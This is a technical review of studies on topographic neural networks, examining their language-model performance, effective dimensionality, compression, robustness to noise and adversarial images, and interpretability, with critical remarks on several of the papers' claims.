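TopoLM is slightly worse than its baseline at its main task, predicting the next token. Its loss on held-out text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the baseline. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The perplexity was 21.7 for TopoLM and 19.4 for the baseline, so TopoLM typically gave the correct token about 10% less probability than the baseline did.

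Rathi and colleagues also ran three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Baseline | TopoLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Whether the model finds the acceptable sentence of a pair such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" more probable. Guessing would score 0.5. | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GLUE | Performance after further training on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a text is positive or negative | 0.65 | 0.68 |
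| Brain-Score | How well a weighted sum of the model's activations predicts brain recordings of people processing the same text, averaged over four datasets | 0.80 | 0.78 |

BLiMP is the most direct test of what the model learned about grammar, because it involves no further training. TopoLM did worse than the baseline in every part of it, and its error rate was 29%, compared with 24% for the baseline.

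TopoLM did better on GLUE. Rathi and colleagues suggest that keeping the spatial loss on during further training stopped the model from overfitting. This is plausible, because some GLUE tasks have few examples. But the comparison involves only one model of each kind, and scores can differ by a few points between training runs by chance. Topoformer-BERT, by contrast, scored lower on GLUE than its baseline. Repeating the further training several times with and without the spatial loss would show whether the gain is real.

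The gap on Brain-Score is small, and TopoLM did better on some of its parts.

The language models in *TopoNets* were about as good as their baseline on BLiMP when trained on Wikipedia, and close to it when trained on 10 billion tokens of web text.

All these language models are small, with roughly 125 million parameters. Topo-Omni is much larger, but it started from an already trained model, so it is unknown how much performance a large topographic model would lose if trained from scratch. The loss could be smaller than in small models, because a wide layer has more units to spare for near-copies. *TopoNets* expects no difficulty with larger models but leaves the test to future work.

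### Counting independent directions

A layer with 25,088 units could in principle vary in thousands of independent ways, but its responses mostly vary in far fewer. Effective dimensionality estimates how many. To compute it, researchers present many inputs, calculate how each pair of units varies together and find the eigenvalues λ of the resulting covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one direction, and the directions are uncorrelated with each other. The formula is

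$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

| Eigenvalues of four directions | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16/4 = 4 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 49/19 = 2.6 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16/16 = 1 |

Directions with little variation barely count, although they may carry information the network needs.

Two units with equal variance and a correlation of *r* have the eigenvalues 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, so their effective dimensionality is 2/(1 + *r*²). It is 2 if they are unrelated, 1.6 at a correlation of 0.5, and 1 if they always agree. For *n* units of equal variance, the formula becomes

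$$\text{ED} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\overline{r^2}},$$

where the bar marks the average of the squared correlation over all pairs. A spatial loss that makes neighbours more correlated therefore lowers the effective dimensionality, unless other pairs become less correlated at the same time.

Margalit and colleagues found this drop in the late layer of their model, whichever training task they used:

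| Training | No spatial loss | Spatial weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels, relative loss | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| Without labels, absolute loss | 27.8 | 6.5 |
| With labels, relative loss | 76.8 | 42.7 |

By the formula above, the drop from 27.8 to 13.2 means that the typical correlation between two units, ignoring sign, rose from about 0.19 to 0.28. This average includes both nearby and distant pairs.

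The average dimensionality of human ventral temporal cortex was 16.7, so the spatial loss brings the main model much closer to the brain. Margalit and colleagues argue that this helps explain why the model's units match individual voxels better. Other layers also settled at around 15, and the researchers suggest that the brain may keep its dimensionality stable in a similar way.

The agreement with 16.7 is weaker evidence than it looks. The human value lies between the values at spatial weights of 0 and 0.25, so some weight in that range would probably match it exactly. The human data also come from voxels. Averaging over many neurons can lower the effective dimensionality and scan noise can raise it, so the value for single neurons could be quite different.

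It is also unclear whether fewer dimensions generally make a model more brain-like. *TopoNets* cites a 2024 paper by Elmoznino and Bonner for the claim that models with fewer dimensions better predict high-level visual cortex, but that paper is titled *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, which is the opposite conclusion.

### Topography or lost accuracy

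Qian and colleagues raised the possibility that topographic networks have fewer dimensions only because they perform worse. If a network has learned fewer distinctions between pictures, its responses might vary in fewer ways, whether or not its units form a map.

*TopoNets* tests this by comparing networks trained at different spatial weights. For the image networks, the researchers computed the effective dimensionality from 20,000 ImageNet pictures, and for the language models from 8,192 text samples. They then correlated it with performance and with the paper's own smoothness score, which is based on response correlations:

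| Effective dimensionality against | Image networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.64 (*p* = 0.06) | 0.37 (*p* = 0.41) |
| Smoothness | −0.85 (*p* = 0.003) | −0.96 (*p* < 0.001) |

The researchers conclude that topography, not lost performance, explains the drop. The data are too thin to rule out an effect of performance, because the correlation of 0.64 is large and missed the usual significance threshold with only about nine networks. The strong relationship between smoothness and effective dimensionality is also partly arithmetic, since both depend on how strongly units correlate. A network with highly correlated neighbours tends to have a high smoothness score and a low effective dimensionality.

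Networks that have a map and no loss of accuracy are better evidence, and Truong and Hasson's ResNet34 experiment provides them. The table gives the effective dimensionality of the smoothed layer at the stronger of the two settings. The last column repeats the calculation after rescaling the layer's responses so that their overall strength is the same for every picture.

| Network | Accuracy | Effective dimensionality | After rescaling |
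|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial loss | 89.2% | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| Weight loss | 89.3% | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Response loss | 89.0% | 1.0 | 44.3 |

The weight loss cut the effective dimensionality by more than half without reducing accuracy, so smoothing can lower dimensionality directly. A weak weight penalty also lowered it in a vision transformer, where 158 directions covered 95% of the variation in one layer, compared with 167 without the penalty. Accuracy was no lower (61.4% against 61.2%).

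The effective dimensionality of 1 under the response loss understates how much the layer can distinguish, because the network still recognised 100 kinds of object. The formula gives almost all its weight to the one strong signal that the whole sheet shares under this loss. Rescaling removes that signal, and when Truong and Hasson passed the rescaled responses to the classifier, accuracy fell by only about 2%. Researchers who report a low effective dimensionality should therefore also check whether a shared signal causes it.

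The drop doesn't happen in every network either. In the small networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, effective dimensionality didn't fall steadily as smoothing increased, and at two strengths of the weight loss it was higher than without a spatial loss.

### Removing weights and shrinking the sheet

If neighbouring units carry similar information, a network might work with fewer weights. *TopoNets* tests this in two ways.

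The researchers first set the smallest weights in each network, by absolute value, to zero. Performance fell as they removed more weights, but it fell less in the topographic versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and GPT-Neo than in the baselines. They take this as a sign that topographic networks rely on fewer, larger weights.

Someone who wants a compressed network needs to know which network is more accurate after pruning, and a smaller fall in accuracy does not show that the topographic one is. At the strongest spatial weight, ResNet-18 had already lost 25% before any pruning, so it had less left to lose. Scattered zeros also save little on their own, because the weight matrix keeps its shape and ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros.

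Shrinking the sheet makes the model smaller. The researchers arranged the weights of a feed-forward layer on its sheet and reduced the sheet's height and width, so that one point stands for several neighbouring units. This works only if neighbouring units have similar weights. If four neighbours have weights of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 for some input, they can share the average of 1.0 with little error. Weights of 1.2, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.7 average to zero, so sharing the average would erase them.

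Shrinking GPT-Neo's smoothed layers by 80% reduced the whole model by only 19%, from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters, because the smoothed matrices hold about 28 million of the original parameters. The saving of 23 million is about four fifths of those 28 million, so the rest of each feed-forward block must have kept its full size.

The paper reports that the topographic models largely kept their performance, especially at high spatial weights. It plots the rise in perplexity but doesn't give a number. The method failed in convolutional networks, where accuracy fell to zero.

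It isn't clear that this is a good way to compress a model. A simple alternative is to train an ordinary model with smaller feed-forward blocks from the start. Another is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and can cut storage by far more than 19%. *TopoNets* compares its models only with non-topographic models compressed in the same way, and these are bound to do badly when their neighbouring weights are unrelated.

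### Noise in the weights

Truong and Hasson tested whether smoothing makes a network more robust. They compared networks trained without a spatial loss to networks trained with either their weight loss or their response loss. They trained ten copies at each setting for small networks and five for ResNet34.

One test added random noise to the weights between the smoothed layer and the final classifier. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by up to 5% with the weight loss and by up to 20% with the response loss. Networks with the weight loss also did better than networks with no spatial loss, and the ranking was similar for small photographs and for ResNet34. The similarities between the weight patterns for different classes also changed least under noise in networks with the weight loss.

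Part of this advantage may come from the scale of the weights rather than the map. A ReLU network can lower the weight loss by shrinking a layer's incoming weights and biases and enlarging its outgoing weights, without changing its outputs. Fixed-size noise in the outgoing weights then changes the outputs less, because it multiplies smaller activations.

The response loss doesn't reward this rescaling, because correlation ignores scale. The ResNet34 test used the same noise sizes for every network, regardless of how large its weights were. Making the noise proportional to the size of each network's weights would show how much of the advantage remains.

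### Damaged pictures and adversarial attacks

In another test, the researchers corrupted the images with white noise, in which every pixel changes independently; pink noise, which has more coarse structure; or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. For ResNet34, they also covered the centre of the image with a round mask.

In the small networks, the response loss usually gave the most robust models. In the earlier version of the study, Truong and Hasson found that the weight loss generally gave models that were more robust to noisy digits. The reversal suggests that these small differences depend on details of the training or analysis.

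The next table gives the accuracy ResNet34 lost, in percentage points, at the strongest level of each kind of damage. Each loss function is at the stronger of its two settings.

| Damage | No spatial loss | Response loss | Weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 26.1 | 27.6 | 25.4 |
| Pink noise | 39.1 | 40.8 | 37.7 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 62.4 | 64.8 | 63.3 |
| Round mask | 47.4 | 46.5 | 49.1 |

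The weight loss helped at every level of white and pink noise, but never by more than about 1.3 points. Salt-and-pepper noise usually harmed the smoothed networks more. Truong and Hasson describe both losses as consistently more robust to white noise, pink noise and masking, but their figures don't support this for the response loss. At the highest noise levels, networks trained with it did worse than networks trained with no spatial loss. All the differences are small compared with the damage the corruptions cause.

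Smoothing made a larger difference to adversarial attacks, which change a picture slightly in order to make a network misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method computes how the loss *L* would change with each pixel of a picture **x**, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L)$$

Truong and Hasson attacked one typical picture from each of the 100 classes, with ε ranging from 1/255 to 16/255 of the full brightness range. The share of pictures that resisted every step size was:

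| Network | Pictures that resisted every attack |
|---|---|
| No spatial loss | 25% |
| Response loss, weaker and stronger | 29% and 36% |
| Weight loss, weaker and stronger | 40% and 50% |

Successful attacks usually needed only about the smallest step, whichever network they targeted. Smoothing therefore increased the number of pictures on which the attack failed altogether, rather than making each picture a little harder to attack.

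This pattern should be interpreted cautiously because the attack method calculates the gradient only once, at the original picture. If the loss curves sharply nearby, that single step can go in a useless direction, while an attack that takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time would still succeed. Truong and Hasson didn't report a test of that kind. They did try to create artificial images that a network would confidently assign to a chosen class, and they succeeded in 96% to 99% of attempts for every type of network. The evidence so far supports better resistance to one weak attack, but not general security against adversarial images.

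### Which units matter and what they respond to

If units with related functions sit together, researchers might understand a network by studying its patches instead of searching through thousands of scattered units. *TopoNets* lists interpretability as a benefit of topography but does not measure it. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) measures interpretability in small vision transformers trained on 100 classes.

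The study calls its penalty TopoLoss, but the penalty uses the squared difference between neighbouring weights, not the blurring formula from *TopoNets*. The results therefore apply to this kind of weight smoothing and may not apply to the original TopoLoss.

The 16 most active units had a stronger influence in the smoothed networks, which the study interprets as a concentration of causal circuits, the sets of units that together produce an answer. These units were only slightly closer together, with the average distance between them falling from 10.6 to 9.9 grid steps. In a compact 4 × 4 block the average would be about 2.1, so the penalty moved the units less than a tenth of the way from a random scatter to such a block.

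The study also asked whether single units became more specialised. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept only. To score this, the researchers measured how a unit's activity was spread over the 100 classes and computed

$$M = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}},$$

where *H* is the entropy of that spread and *H*<sub>max</sub> is its highest possible value, which occurs when the unit responds equally to every class. With four classes, a unit that responds to just one scores 1, a unit that responds equally to two scores 0.5, and a unit that responds equally to all four scores 0.

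The average specialisation score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About one unit in the layer of 384 scored above 0.5 without the penalty, and about three did with it. The score can miss some kinds of specialisation because it treats the 100 classes as the only concepts. For example, a unit that responds only to fur would look unspecialised if many of the classes are furry animals.

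Another test used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, even if single units don't. With the strongest penalty, the average number of active features per token fell from 1,274 to 1,134, and the share of features that were almost never active rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. The study interprets these changes as a sign that the network mixes fewer concepts together.

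Two problems cast doubt on that conclusion. The networks with the strongest penalty were also less accurate, and accuracy alone accounts for 72% of the variation in the number of active features across the nine networks. The study acknowledges this and suggests comparing networks of equal accuracy. The autoencoders also don't seem to have worked as described. The paper specifies a type that keeps only the 32 strongest of 2,048 features, yet it reports more than a thousand active at once. If more than half of the features are active for every token, the autoencoder has not broken the activations down into a few concepts.

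The effect on circuits was weaker in a smaller, four-layer transformer. Its 16 most active units had at most 1.42 times the effect of random ones, compared with 2.79 times in the larger model. The smaller model also differed in width, accuracy and length of training, and the researchers trained it only once at each setting.

Truong and Hasson found that the effect of smoothing on single units depends on the loss and the images. They counted "expert" units, which respond more strongly to a picture of their preferred class than to a picture of another class at least 90% of the time. The response loss produced more of these than the weight loss or no spatial loss, on both handwritten digits and small photographs. The gap between an expert's best and second-best class shrank with smoothing on digits but grew on photographs. Smoothing also made units in ResNet34 less selective about which pictures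 they responded to, as the average unit gave no response to about 35% of the pictures without a spatial loss and to 18% or less with either loss.
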